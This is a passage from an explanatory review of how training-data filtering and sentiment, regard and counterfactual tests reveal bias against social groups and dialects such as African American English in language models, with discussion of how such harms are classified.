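If *ε* is 0.01 and the text has 100 tokens, the loss increases by at most 0.046. A filter could therefore block 99% of what a model writes about female actors and barely change the loss. This makes a small gap in loss between groups weak evidence that a model treats them alike, though a large gap is good evidence that it treats them differently.

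### Effects on general ability

Filters also affect people who have nothing to do with the removed text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on differently filtered versions of C4 and another corpus, the Pile. Their C4 had not gone through the blocklist. They trained each model further on standard tasks before testing it, so the differences below remained even after that step.

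| Text removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in average question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Most toxic, lenient threshold | 98% | +0.2% |
| Most toxic, strict threshold | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality, lenient threshold | 91% | +2.5% |
| Lowest quality, strict threshold | 46% | +0.7% |
| Highest quality | 73% | −3.1% |

Toxicity filters made models less likely to write toxic text but worse at recognising it, which matters to anyone who wants to use a model for moderation. Quality filters improved question answering and the recognition of toxicity, but increased toxic output. Having less training text probably doesn't explain all of the damage from toxicity filters, since quality filters removed similar amounts and scores went up.

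These results are mostly averages over benchmarks, and an average can hide worse performance for a small group. If 1% of a test's questions were in AAE, a model could get all of them wrong and its score would fall by at most one percentage point.

Filtering can also reduce bias. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) describes an experiment with small models whose training text is limited to roughly what a child might encounter. About 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them significantly reduced the models' measured bias and slightly hurt their performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt performance as much but did not reduce bias as much. This comparison, which Welbl and colleagues lacked, is good evidence that toxic text itself contributes to bias. Having another model rewrite the toxic sentences slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly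 little, perhaps because the rewriting model added biases.

The case for quality filters may weaken as developers use more computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri (2026) studied training when computing power is plentiful and good text is scarce. Large models trained for long enough tolerated supposedly poor text and even benefited from it. Mohri concludes that eventually no existing filter is likely to beat training directly on Common Crawl. If so, developers of the largest models could keep much more text from under-represented groups without losing performance, though they would still have to deal with the toxic text they kept.

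### Whether later training can replace filtering

Most people use models that developers have trained further after pretraining, so a toxic pretrained model needn't become a toxic product. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested whether toxic text might even help. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, varying the 4chan share from 0% to 25%. They trained each version twice.

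As expected, more 4chan text generally made the pretrained model more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. The table gives average toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset of harmless and toxic statements about 13 groups.

| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
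| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers (DPO) | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering means shifting a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Strong steering also made the models' general predictions worse, and it harmed the 4chan model more than the C4 model. The fairest comparison may therefore be between the 4chan model with weak steering and the C4 model with strong steering. In that comparison, the 4chan model was less toxic on this test (16.3 against 19.8) and lost less of its general ability. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10% made steering less effective.

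Li and colleagues think the model learns a clearer concept of toxicity when it sees more examples. A model has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions. They measure the entanglement of feature *i* by comparing its direction *v* with every other feature's:

entanglement of *i* = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|

A feature's entanglement is 0 if its direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, rare features became less entangled as more examples of them were added. Pushing a model away from an entangled concept also pushes it away from other concepts that share its direction.

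By the same mechanism, suppressing vulgarity could also suppress AAE if a model has seen little of the dialect outside explicit lyrics. This is speculation, because the experiment measured only toxicity and general ability, and 4chan posts are not representative of the AAE pages that filters remove. The results do show that a developer can keep some toxic text in a corpus and still get a less toxic model.

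The evidence is mixed on whether the effects of filtering last. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studied text about AI systems, reports that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after further training. But *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats durably kept models from acquiring that knowledge, even when people later tampered with the models. Filtering toxic text doesn't seem to protect against toxic output as durably. *Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works well for suppressing knowledge but less well for preventing other kinds of harmful behaviour.

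Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also found that filtering can remove knowledge. They filtered medical text out of the training data for models of widely varying sizes, and the effect was stronger in larger models. For the largest, filtering individual tokens meant that learning about medicine took 7,000 times as much computation. Larger models evidently don't always recover filtered knowledge from the remaining data.

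Understanding a dialect is probably more like knowing medicine than like being polite, because it requires knowing what words and constructions mean. If so, later training could also provide the main benefit of toxicity filters, but it would have more trouble restoring the knowledge of AAE they removed, which could leave AAE speakers at a lasting disadvantage. The comparison with medicine is limited, however, because Rathi and Radford set out to remove a whole subject, whereas C4's blocklist left more than half of the documents labelled AAE. Developers can also add AAE in later training.

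### How researchers classify the exclusion

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* calls the blocklist's exclusion of minority text an allocational harm. The paper argues that models trained on the remaining text will work poorly on text from and about minorities, and so exclude these groups from the benefits of technology such as translation and search. It uses "representational harm" instead for the negative language that surrounds some ethnic groups in C4. The paper does not compare models trained with and without the blocklist, so the poor performance is a prediction.

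Stranisci and Hardmeier go further in a footnote that defines allocative harms as including all forms of under-representation. They attribute the distinction between allocative and representational harms to Blodgett and colleagues' survey, but the survey classed under-representation as a representational harm, as Crawford did in the 2017 keynote. In their 2026 audit, Stranisci and colleagues instead describe the removal of text about marginalised groups as "epistemic erasure" and discuss it in terms of representational harm.

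*The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a guide for developers, uses yet another label. Jesse Dodge and Maarten Sap, who co-wrote the 2021 audit of C4, also co-wrote this guide. The guide gives three rather similar cases three different labels.

| Case | Label in the Playbook |
|---|---|
| C4's blocklist removes AAE, Hispanic English and some LGBTQ+ identity words | Quality-of-service harm |
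| Researchers collect text only from sites that are easy to copy | Representational harm (erasure) |
| A language filter removes non-standard English | Both |

Each label is defensible on its own. The C4 entry focuses on people for whom the resulting tools won't work, while the entry on convenient sites focuses on people the dataset leaves out. But C4's blocklist also leaves people out, and a model trained only on convenient sites may also work badly for some users. The labels seem to differ more because the entries focus on different consequences than because the cases themselves differ.

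Degraded service can also be classified as a representational harm. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a set of 175 prompts for testing how chatbots treat disabled people, lists "Allocational harms, quality of service" as a subcategory of representational harms. The subcategory covers answers that get worse once a user discloses a disability. This makes some sense, because a worse answer can imply something about the user. In one of the paper's examples, a Deaf person asks about careers and gets a list of jobs that Deaf people can have. The list is less useful than a normal answer, and it implies that most jobs are out of reach. A chatbot that simply misunderstands a sentence in AAE gives poor service without necessarily implying anything about the speaker.

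Xu and colleagues also use "representational harms" for two different effects. One is that AAE speakers may have to switch to mainstream English to get a system to work, which is closer to a quality-of-service harm. The other is that a system that avoids a group's language or identity can add to existing stigma, which fits the label better. They mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

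### What the resource is and who loses it

If filtering is an allocational harm, it must allocate something, and one candidate is a place in the corpus. The people who wrote the removed pages would lose that place as soon as the filter ran, but it isn't clear that they would mind. A place in a corpus brings a writer no readers or money, and some writers would refuse it if asked. It does bring a tiny influence over how the model writes, and a group whose pages are nearly all missing has little of that influence. Anyone who thinks groups are entitled to a share of this influence could call losing it an allocational harm, but would need to say what a fair share is.

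A working system is a better candidate for the resource being withheld. The people deprived of it are users, who may never have written a web page, and they lose it only when they try to use the system. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* includes services among the things a system can allocate, so under its definition this would be an allocational harm. Authors who treat quality of service as a separate category would use that label instead. This disagreement is mostly about terminology, because both sides would look for the same gap in performance.

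Removing a page from the training data can affect its author and the group it describes differently when the author is not a member of that group. For example, if a blocklist removes a heterosexual doctor's page on fertility treatment for lesbian couples, the doctor loses a place in the corpus, but lesbian users would get poorer medical answers.

Erasure doesn't require a resource at all. It concerns whether a group appears, and in what light. The difficulty is that hardly anyone reads a pretraining corpus, so a missing page doesn't by itself change how anyone sees the group. The label fits better once the model produces something, such as a story about a city in which nobody speaks AAE. (Corvi and colleagues likewise locate representational harm in a system's outputs.)

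Treating removal as a representational harm also means comparing it with the harm of keeping the text. The two students who judged sentences for Stranisci and colleagues noted representational harms of both kinds for much the same kind of advertisement. They gave the presentation of sex workers as commodities as a reason to remove 41 sentences, and the loss of sex workers' visibility as a reason to keep 22 similar ones.

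### One page from filter to decision

In an invented example, a mother in Memphis writes a blog post in African American English (AAE) about managing her son's asthma. The post contains one swear word, so a blocklist removes it. Another parent, who also writes in AAE, later asks a chatbot about a child's breathing.

| Step | Possible loss | Label that fits | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter removes the post | Its author loses a little influence over the model | Under-representation, which may lead to harm | Removal rates for correctly identified AAE, and a baseline |
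| A developer trains the model | Nobody has lost anything yet | None | Models trained with and without such posts |
| The parent asks for advice | Time, or a useful answer | Quality-of-service harm | Tests with AAE speakers doing real tasks |
| The chatbot imitates AAE as a string of slang | The standing of AAE speakers | Representational harm | Speakers' judgments of many outputs, or studies of readers |
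| A clinic's program ranks the parent's message as less urgent | An earlier appointment | Allocational harm | Decisions on matched messages, and records of who got appointments |

No experiment could detect the effect of this one post, because a model trained on hundreds of millions of documents would behave almost identically with or without it. Researchers can instead test the effect of the rule that removed the post along with many others like it, and the parent's complaint would be about that rule.

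The last three steps don't necessarily lead to one another. The chatbot might interpret the parent's words perfectly and still write a caricature of AAE when somebody asks for a rap. The clinic's program could rank the message correctly even if it predicts the wording poorly. Each step also has other possible causes. AAE was scarce in C4 before the blocklist was applied, so the chatbot might have failed the parent even if the filter had kept every post.

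The 2021 experiments are mainly evidence for the second step. They show that training against toxicity makes models worse at predicting AAE, and the crowdworkers' ratings suggest that people would notice some of the difference. Deas and colleagues add evidence about the first step, because most of the newer filters they tested gave lower scores to web pages labelled AAE.

The evidence therefore best supports calling the effect of toxicity filtering on AAE speakers a quality-of-service harm, provided that the loss in prediction carries over to real tasks. Allocational harm in the narrower sense of lost jobs, loans or appointments is a reasonable worry, but evidence for it has to come from studying how models are used in those decisions.

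### What the label changes for a developer

A developer who sees filtering as an unfair allocation of places in a corpus would measure removal rates and try to equalise them. This would do little for the shortage of AAE in C4, because the blocklist caused little of it. A developer concerned with quality of service would test whether the finished model understands AAE. If it doesn't, adding transcripts of conversations whose speakers had agreed to their use could help, even if the filter stayed the same.

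To assess representational harm, researchers would instead check what the AAE left after filtering consists of and how the model writes AAE. Reducing one kind of harm can worsen the other. For example, adding a large collection of hip-hop lyrics would increase AAE's share of the corpus and might help a model understand slang, but it could also make the model's own AAE more of a caricature.

Some changes to filtering would help however its harm is classified. Rathi and Radford found that, for the same reduction in the unwanted ability, filtering tokens damaged other abilities less than filtering whole documents. A filter like theirs might let the model learn from the rest of the asthma post without learning from the swear word. It would be less suitable for reclaimed slurs, because a model needs to see them in context to learn that they aren't always abusive.

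A developer could also test the filter directly, without first deciding whether the harm is allocational or representational. The developer would train one model on the filtered corpus, another on the unfiltered corpus and a third on a random sample as large as the filtered corpus, then give all three the same safety training. AAE speakers could use each model for tasks such as finding medical advice, while raters who know the dialect judged its outputs for toxicity and caricature. If the unfiltered model served AAE speakers better and was no more toxic, there would be little reason to keep the filter. If it served them better but was more toxic, the developer would at least know how much the filter reduced toxicity and how much it worsened the service.

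## What tests of sentiment toward social groups found

Researchers use "sentiment bias" for three things: the feeling expressed near a group's name in a corpus, the feeling in what a model writes about a group, and a sentiment classifier's errors on text that mentions or comes from a group. Studies published between 2018 and 2021 found gaps between groups on all three, but in systems that are now obsolete. Results on newer models are harder to interpret, partly because a standard test did not distinguish between six of them. Researchers usually treat gaps in a corpus or in a model's output as representational harms. A classifier's errors cause allocational harm only if a decision depends on its scores.

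### Feeling near a group's name in C4

Besides auditing C4's blocklist, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* looked for the source of a bias in a model trained on C4. The model, UnifiedQA, is a version of T5 further trained to answer questions. Dodge and colleagues gave it 294,000 multiple-choice questions, each comparing two of 15 ethnicities. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman are taking classes together, and the model must say which was "a bad driver". Nothing in the question supports either answer. Each question had a counterpart that asked about something good.

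An ethnicity scored a point when the model chose it for something good or chose the other ethnicity for something bad, so a model with no preference would give every ethnicity about 50%. "Jewish" scored 67.1% and "Arab" 37.0%. Scores also differed between words that refer to largely the same people. "Hispanic" scored 50.8% but "Latino" 43.1%, and "African-American" scored 44.3% but "Black" 39.3%, so the scores partly measure associations with a word.

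Dodge and colleagues then checked whether C4 itself was more positive about one group. They counted the positive and negative words in every paragraph containing "Jewish" or "Arab". Their main word list contained the 250 most positive and 250 most negative words, based on average scores across many Reddit communities. They repeated the count with the list from VADER, a widely used sentiment program, and with a short list taken from the test questions. They also used the Reddit list on pages from two news sites.

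| Text | Word list | Positive share near "Jewish" | Positive share near "Arab" | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | Reddit | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 |
| All of C4 | VADER | Not reported | Not reported | 2.0 |
| All of C4 | Test questions | Not reported | Not reported | 1.4 |
| New York Times | Reddit | 74.0% | 69.5% | 4.5 |
| Al Jazeera | Reddit | 42.5% | 42.8% | −0.3 |

"Jewish" scored more positively on all three lists across C4 as a whole, which is some evidence that the direction of the gap is real. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the Reddit list, which Dodge and colleagues believed was the most robust, gave a gap nearly four times as large as VADER's.

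The gap did not show up in Al Jazeera's articles, but the samples from the news sites were small. Only about 1,600 positive or negative words appeared near "Jewish" in Al Jazeera's text, so a real gap of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

More strikingly, words near both names were far less positive in Al Jazeera than in C4 as a whole, perhaps because much of its coverage is about conflict. A difference in topics could produce a gap even if no website treated the two groups differently. Suppose that 45% of sentiment words in war reporting and 75% of those elsewhere are positive, whichever group a paragraph mentions. If war reporting supplies 10% of the words near "Jewish" and 30% of those near "Arab", the overall shares are:

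"Jewish": 0.1 × 45% + 0.9 × 75% = 72%

"Arab": 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 75% = 66%

Removing hostile writing about Arabs would then do little to close the gap, though the gap could still be harmful, since a model might learn to associate Arabs with war. Counting words also can't establish whom a feeling is about. For example, "An Arab doctor treated the victims of a brutal attack" puts "brutal" near "Arab" while describing an Arab person favourably.

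Dodge and colleagues say they have not shown a causal link between the words in C4 and the model's answers. They compared only two ethnicities, which they chose because the model's answers about them differed greatly. A stronger test would check whether sentiment in the text matches sentiment in the model's answers across all 15 ethnicities, or train models on versions of C4 with different amounts of negative text about one group. UnifiedQA's further training could also have added or removed bias.

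*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) also suggests that word counts are a poor guide to what a model does. It had an older model trained on hospital notes predict a missing word in sentences from the notes, while varying the patient's stated race and gender. Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 ran in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in white patients' notes, but the model gave it a lower probability in a sentence about a Black woman than in one about a white man.

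Soetan concludes that the model generated most of this bias itself. That goes further than the evidence, because about 16 of the 32 differences would run the opposite way if the notes and the model's predictions were unrelated. Soetan also took patients' race from hospital records, so if the notes seldom mentioned race, the model had little chance to learn how the notes differed by race.

### Regard for a group in a model's output

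In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) argued that sentiment, the overall feeling of a sentence, is an imperfect measure of how a model writes about a group. They proposed measuring "regard", or how a sentence makes the person or group in it look. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but shows negative regard for XYZ. "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but shows positive regard.

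The researchers tested the smallest version of GPT-2 and an older Google model with prompts such as "The woman worked as" and "The gay person was known for". The prompts covered women, men, Black people, White people, gay people and straight people. Half were about jobs and half were about how other people saw the person. Three annotators then labelled 360 of the resulting sentences for sentiment and regard. The researchers had replaced the group's name with "XYZ" so that it wouldn't influence the labels.

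The annotators' sentiment and regard labels agreed closely for sentences about a person's reputation, with a correlation of 0.95, but less closely for sentences about jobs, with a correlation of 0.70. People usually describe jobs in neutral words, even jobs they look down on. For example, two sentiment programs rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral. Overall, VADER's scores had a correlation of only 0.61 with the regard labels.

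Sheng and colleagues trained a regard classifier on the labels and ran it on 500 sentences for each group in each context. GPT-2's sentences showed negative regard more often for Black people than for White people, and more often for gay people than for straight people. Sentences about reputation showed more negative regard for men, while sentences about jobs showed more for women and often included the word "prostitute". The gaps in negative scores were generally larger for regard than for VADER's sentiment, so a study using sentiment alone might have understated the bias.

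Sheng and colleagues trained the classifier on only 212 sentences and tested it on 30. It classified a little under 80% of the test sentences correctly, but with so few of them, its true accuracy could be about 15 percentage points higher or lower.

Hiding the group's name keeps annotators from marking a sentence down because it is about a Black man, but it also keeps them from noticing that calling a Black man a pimp repeats a racial stereotype. The sentence gets the same regard score whoever it is about, so the racial bias shows up only when researchers compare how often the model writes such sentences about different groups.

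Sheng and colleagues define a negative text as one that causes people to perceive a group negatively, which resembles Chien and Danks's later view that representational harm is a change in someone's mind. But the study measured annotators' judgments of sentences and didn't check whether anyone's opinion of a group had changed. Like most tests of representational harm, it provides evidence about outputs.

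### Counterfactual sentiment tests

A counterfactual test changes only the group in a prompt and checks whether the sentiment of the model's continuations changes. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave GPT-2 one prompt beginning "My friend is a baker, and we" and another beginning "My friend is an accountant, and we". They generated 1,000 continuations of each and scored them with Google's sentiment program from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

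They compared the two sets of scores with a measure called the Wasserstein-1 distance. Let *S* be the score of a continuation of the first prompt and *S′* the score of a continuation of the second:

*W*₁ = average over thresholds τ from 0 to 1 of |P(*S* > τ) − P(*S′* > τ)|

At each threshold, the share of continuations that score above it may differ between the prompts. The distance is the average of these differences over all thresholds, which avoids having to choose one score as the boundary between positive and negative.

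An invented example shows why Huang and colleagues didn't simply compare average sentiment scores. Suppose a model writes four continuations about a man and four about a woman.

| Prompt | Scores, from lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| About a man | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| About a woman | 0.1, 0.3, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 |

When both sets are the same size, the distance equals the average gap between the two lowest scores, the two second-lowest, and so on:

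*W*₁ = (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.25

The averages are identical, but the model writes about the woman in more extreme terms, so the distance is greater than zero. For the baker and the accountant, the distance was 0.13, with the baker getting the more positive continuations. The distance is never negative, so researchers have to look at the scores to see which group got the more positive continuations.

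Huang and colleagues then trained two models of their own, one on news and one on Wikipedia, and varied the countries, occupations and first names in their prompts. Because a sentiment program can itself be biased, they used three. One only counted positive and negative words, so it was less accurate, but a group's name could not affect its scores. The programs' scores correlated with human ratings at 0.67 to 0.79.

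The researchers also tried to reduce the bias by training the models to have similar internal states for prompts that differed only in the group they named. In a check with human ratings, this cut the distance between "designer" and "accountant" from 0.333 to 0.056, and between "Libya" and "Iceland" from 0.291 to 0.155. Each figure came from 50 sentences per prompt. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, two samples of 50 from the same source would differ by about 0.06 by chance, so a distance of 0.056 may indicate almost no bias.

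However, the less biased models also wrote continuations that were less relevant to their prompts. The news model originally mentioned the occupation again in 9.9% of its continuations, but in only 2.4% at one of the strongest settings. The Wikipedia model's share fell from 24.3% to 2.0%. A model could score perfectly on the test by writing continuations that had nothing to do with the group, which would come close to erasure if the group were an ethnic minority rather than an occupation.

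Not every gap in sentiment is unfair. A model trained on news may write more negatively about Libya than about Iceland because Libya has had a civil war. Huang and colleagues' test measures differences in sentiment, but they leave it to others, such as lawmakers or regulators, to decide which differences a model should avoid.

### Errors in sentiment classifiers

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) was the largest early test of sentiment classifiers. It introduced the Equity Evaluation Corpus, which contains 8,640 short sentences made from 11 templates. Seven templates include an emotion word ("The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking"), and the other four are neutral ("I saw Latisha in the market"). The sentences refer to people using ten pairs of gendered phrases, such as "my daughter" and "my son", and 40 first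 names, half associated with African Americans and half with European Americans.

The corpus served as a hidden second test in a 2018 competition on judging emotion in tweets. Fifty teams submitted 219 sets of predictions, which scored either the intensity of one emotion or how positive the text was ("valence") on a scale from 0 to 1. A fair system should give the same score to two sentences that differ only in the person's gender or race, but most of the systems didn't.

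| Score | No consistent gender gap | Higher for women | Higher for men | No consistent race gap | Higher for African American names | Higher for European American names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 12 | 21 | 13 | 11 | 28 | 7 |
| Fear | 11 | 12 | 23 | 5 | 29 | 12 |
| Joy | 12 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 30 |
| Sadness | 12 | 18 | 16 | 6 | 35 | 5 |
| Valence | 5 | 22 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Of the 219 submissions, 167 had a consistent gender gap and 186 had a consistent race gap. Most systems rated sentences with African American names as angrier, more fearful and sadder, and those with European American names as more joyful and more positive.

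The gaps were usually small. Among submissions with a consistent gap, the average difference was at most 0.03, or 3% of the scale. The largest difference for any pair of sentences was 0.34. The race gaps were smaller than the gender gaps, but the two aren't directly comparable because Kiritchenko and Mohammad averaged scores over 20 names for each race, while most of their gender comparisons used a single pair of phrases. Averaging evens out unusual scores for individual names.

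Systems without a consistent gender gap on the four emotions were not necessarily fair. Their differences within pairs averaged about 0.04, larger than in systems with a consistent gap, but went in both directions and cancelled out. Most of these systems also performed poorly on the tweets.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not identify the cause of the gaps because the teams had used many different methods and data sources. Part of the bias probably came from the labelled tweets that the organisers supplied, since a simple system trained only on these tweets also had small gaps. But that system mostly gave higher anger, fear and sadness scores to European American names, the reverse of the more common pattern. The more common pattern may therefore have come from the word lists, embeddings and other resources that teams added.

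The corpus tests classifiers only on sentences that mention a group. Kiritchenko and Mohammad left testing classifiers' accuracy on text written by different groups to later work. The closest evidence described so far is that toxicity detectors rated tweets in African American English (AAE) as more offensive. A classifier that misclassifies AAE serves its speakers worse, whoever they are writing about.

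Classifier errors also distort measurements of a model's output. The gap that researchers measure between groups A and B is:

measured gap = true gap + (average error on A − average error on B)

If a sentiment-scoring program scores sentences about group A 0.03 too low but makes no such error for group B, a model that writes identically about both will appear biased against group A by 0.03. An error of that size could not explain the 0.13 gap between bakers and accountants, but it could explain many smaller gaps. Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023) warn in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* that regard and toxicity classifiers can have social biases too. Researchers could avoid part of the problem by hiding the group's name before scoring, as Sheng and colleagues did for their annotators.

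### Problems with paired sentences

Many bias tests compare two nearly identical sentences, and the pairs are often badly made. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined four such tests. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs check whether a model prefers stereotyped sentences, while WinoBias and Winogender check how a program matches pronouns to occupations. The title comes from a StereoSet item that was supposed to measure a racial stereotype but began with a sentence about liking Norwegian salmon.

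Four of the researchers checked samples of each test for flaws. They found no flaws in 58% of the Winogender items, 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items and 0% of StereoSet's two-sentence items. Some flaws were just typing or grammar mistakes, but fixing these would have raised the share of flawless CrowS-Pairs items only to 7%, because most items had deeper problems.

One pair in CrowS-Pairs is about whether a Scottish or an American horse will win a race, which has nothing to do with an oppressed social group. Another pair describes Vince as either poor or rich, "so he had very little money". Only "poor" makes sense there, but if a model scores that version higher, the test counts this as a preference for a stereotype.

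A harder problem to fix is that people seldom write "straight man" or "White person" unless they are drawing a contrast, so a model may react to the unusual phrase rather than to the group. Sheng and colleagues' prompts also have this problem, since they compare "the gay person" with "the straight person". Test designers can either name both groups and get unnatural sentences, or leave the majority group unnamed and change both the group and whether it is named.

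The Equity Evaluation Corpus, which was not one of the four tests, avoids many of their flaws. Its sentences were checked for grammar, and the right result is clear because "my son feels devastated" is as sad as "my daughter feels devastated". But its race comparisons rely entirely on first names, and Blodgett and colleagues (2021) point out that nobody had tested how reliably names stand in for racial groups in such pairs. A system might score sentences with "Lakisha" differently because the name is rare in its training data or because it suggests a certain age or social class. The gender results are more reliable because most come from phrases such as "my aunt" and "my uncle".

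Test designers have accepted some of this criticism. The creators of CrowS-Pairs no longer recommend using it, according to Hosseini and colleagues. Huang and colleagues had already acknowledged that fixed templates lack context and called better methods an important open problem. The critics worried that their criticism might discourage people from testing models at all. They recommended stating exactly what a test should measure and involving experts, including people who have experienced harmful language.

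Hosseini and colleagues tried a test that did not use paired statements. They took 6,541 harmful and harmless statements about 13 groups, which human annotators had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5, and checked which kind was more probable under 24 older models. They divided each statement's perplexity by its toxicity rating. A model's "safety score" was the share of comparisons in which a harmful statement had a higher result than a harmless one. Every model scored below 0.5 for every group, which they describe as far worse than ideal.

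The division probably explains much of this result. For the GPT-2 models, the average log-perplexity was 3.67 for harmful statements and 3.45 for harmless ones, so the models assigned slightly lower probability to the harmful statements. These averages correspond to perplexities of about 39 and 31. Dividing the first by a toxicity rating of 4 and the second by 1 gives about 10 and 31, which reverses the order. The test is therefore hard to interpret, even though it avoids the problems of paired sentences.

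### Positive stereotypes

A sentiment score can also miss stereotypes, because many of them are positive. "Asians are good at math" has a positive tone and speaks well of Asians, so sentiment and regard classifiers would probably both rate it as positive. Corvi and colleagues count positive stereotypes as stereotyping. Their examples include the idea of Asian Americans as a "model minority" and benevolent sexism, which flatters women in ways that keep them in a subordinate role.

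*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, estimates that about 59% of the stereotypes in StereoSet have positive connotations, though it also describes the dataset as negative overall. The survey applied several scoring programs to 1,000 StereoSet items. VADER gave stereotyped sentences a lower average sentiment score than the other sentences, but regard scores were almost the same for stereotypes and anti-stereotypes.

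The regard measure gives stereotypes and their opposites the same score. The survey treats this as a strength, because the scores don't seem to react to superficial features of the wording, but it means the measure can't detect stereotyping. It may still help determine whether a model shows more respect to one group than to another, which is what Sheng and colleagues designed it for.

The same limitation affects the C4 study. UnifiedQA's high score for "Jewish" doesn't show that the model was free of antisemitism, because antisemitic stereotypes often present Jews as unusually rich or powerful, and a simple count of positive answers could include these associations.

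A sentiment test can be useful even if it finds only one kind of problem, since researchers can use a separate test for stereotypes. But this does not justify the habit of reporting a small sentiment gap as evidence that a model is unbiased. Researchers could also report gaps in both directions and read some of the sentences behind them, because an unusually positive set of outputs about one group may be the same compliment repeated many times.

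### Results on newer models

Most of the models described so far are from 2021 or earlier. GPT-2 often continued a prompt with the kind of crude text it had learned from the web, whereas developers now train chatbots to avoid openly insulting people. Findings that models described people as pimps or prostitutes are therefore poor evidence about current systems.

*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) ran BOLD, a set of prompts taken from Wikipedia, on six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and scored the output for sentiment, regard and toxicity. BOLD found no reliable difference between the models in any of the 15 possible pairs. The paper's own test compares a model's predictions about who will get something, such as a job, with its judgments about who should. That test distinguished the models in 13 of the 15 pairs.

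A company choosing among these six models would have learned little from their BOLD scores, even though the models behaved quite differently on another test. BOLD's encyclopedic prompts may give a model that writes politely few chances to produce anything negative. The result doesn't show that the models are unbiased, since they could all have similar biases. BOLD may also still be useful, because the number of pairs a test can separate depends partly on its sample size, as Bhargava and colleagues note.

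Other recent studies use smaller or older models. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, prompts about the same six groups that Sheng and colleagues used. A regard classifier labelled 10.7% of the model's 6,000 continuations as negative and 45.5% as positive. One of the paper's methods for reducing bias lowered the negative share to 5.55% and raised the positive share to 73.5%. The true drop in negative text could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 10.6 percentage points. That range is wide for 6,000 texts, probably because they came from only 60 prompts.

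These percentages combine all six groups, so they don't show whether the model wrote more negatively about some groups than others. Suppose 12% of its texts about gay people and 8% of those about straight people are negative. If a change to the model cuts the figures to 7% and 3%, both groups are the subject of fewer negative texts, but the gap is still four points. Readers need both the overall level, which indicates how much demeaning text people will see, and the gap, which indicates whether more of it is about some groups than others.

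Newer work also tries to correct for subjects that are negative by nature. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares a model's text with a Wikipedia passage on the same subject:

relative negative regard = negative regard in the model's text − negative regard in the Wikipedia text

If a Wikipedia passage about the persecution of a group scores 0.60 for negative regard and the model's version scores 0.65, the model adds 0.05. Comparing the two scores is fairer than expecting the model to write positively about persecution. But this makes Wikipedia the standard, so if Wikipedia is biased against a group, a model that copies the bias will get a perfect score.

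Tests in other languages still find differences. *Out of Sight Out of Mind, Out of Sight Out of Mind* (2025) used the HONEST test, which measures how often models complete sentences about a group in hurtful ways. Across nine models and prompts in Arabic, German and English, average scores were higher for marginalised groups than for dominant ones, and particularly high for people in more than one marginalised group. The models included Llama 3 and BLOOM, so the results are better evidence about open models of the past few years than about today's best chatbots.

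Bias depends on the task as well as the model. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o favoured some groups when making decisions but summarised text about different groups fairly evenly. A model that writes equally warmly about all groups may therefore still choose between them unfairly.

### Which kind of harm each test measures

Dodge and colleagues classify the sentiment gap between "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4 as a representational harm. Few people read the corpus itself, so the gap is better evidence of a possible source of harm than of harm that has already occurred.

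Negative text from a model is a clearer case of representational harm because people read it, but a sentiment score doesn't identify which harm has occurred, or whether any has. A factual sentence about discrimination against gay people, which Corvi and colleagues don't count as harmful, would probably get a negative score. Training a model to avoid every negative sentence about gay people would shrink the sentiment gap, but it might also stop the model from discussing discrimination at all, which would leave out an important fact about gay people's lives.

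Often nobody sees a classifier's score, and an error in it does allocational harm only when somebody uses the score to distribute something. Kiritchenko and Mohammad give the example of a customer support system that answers an angry man before an equally angry woman.

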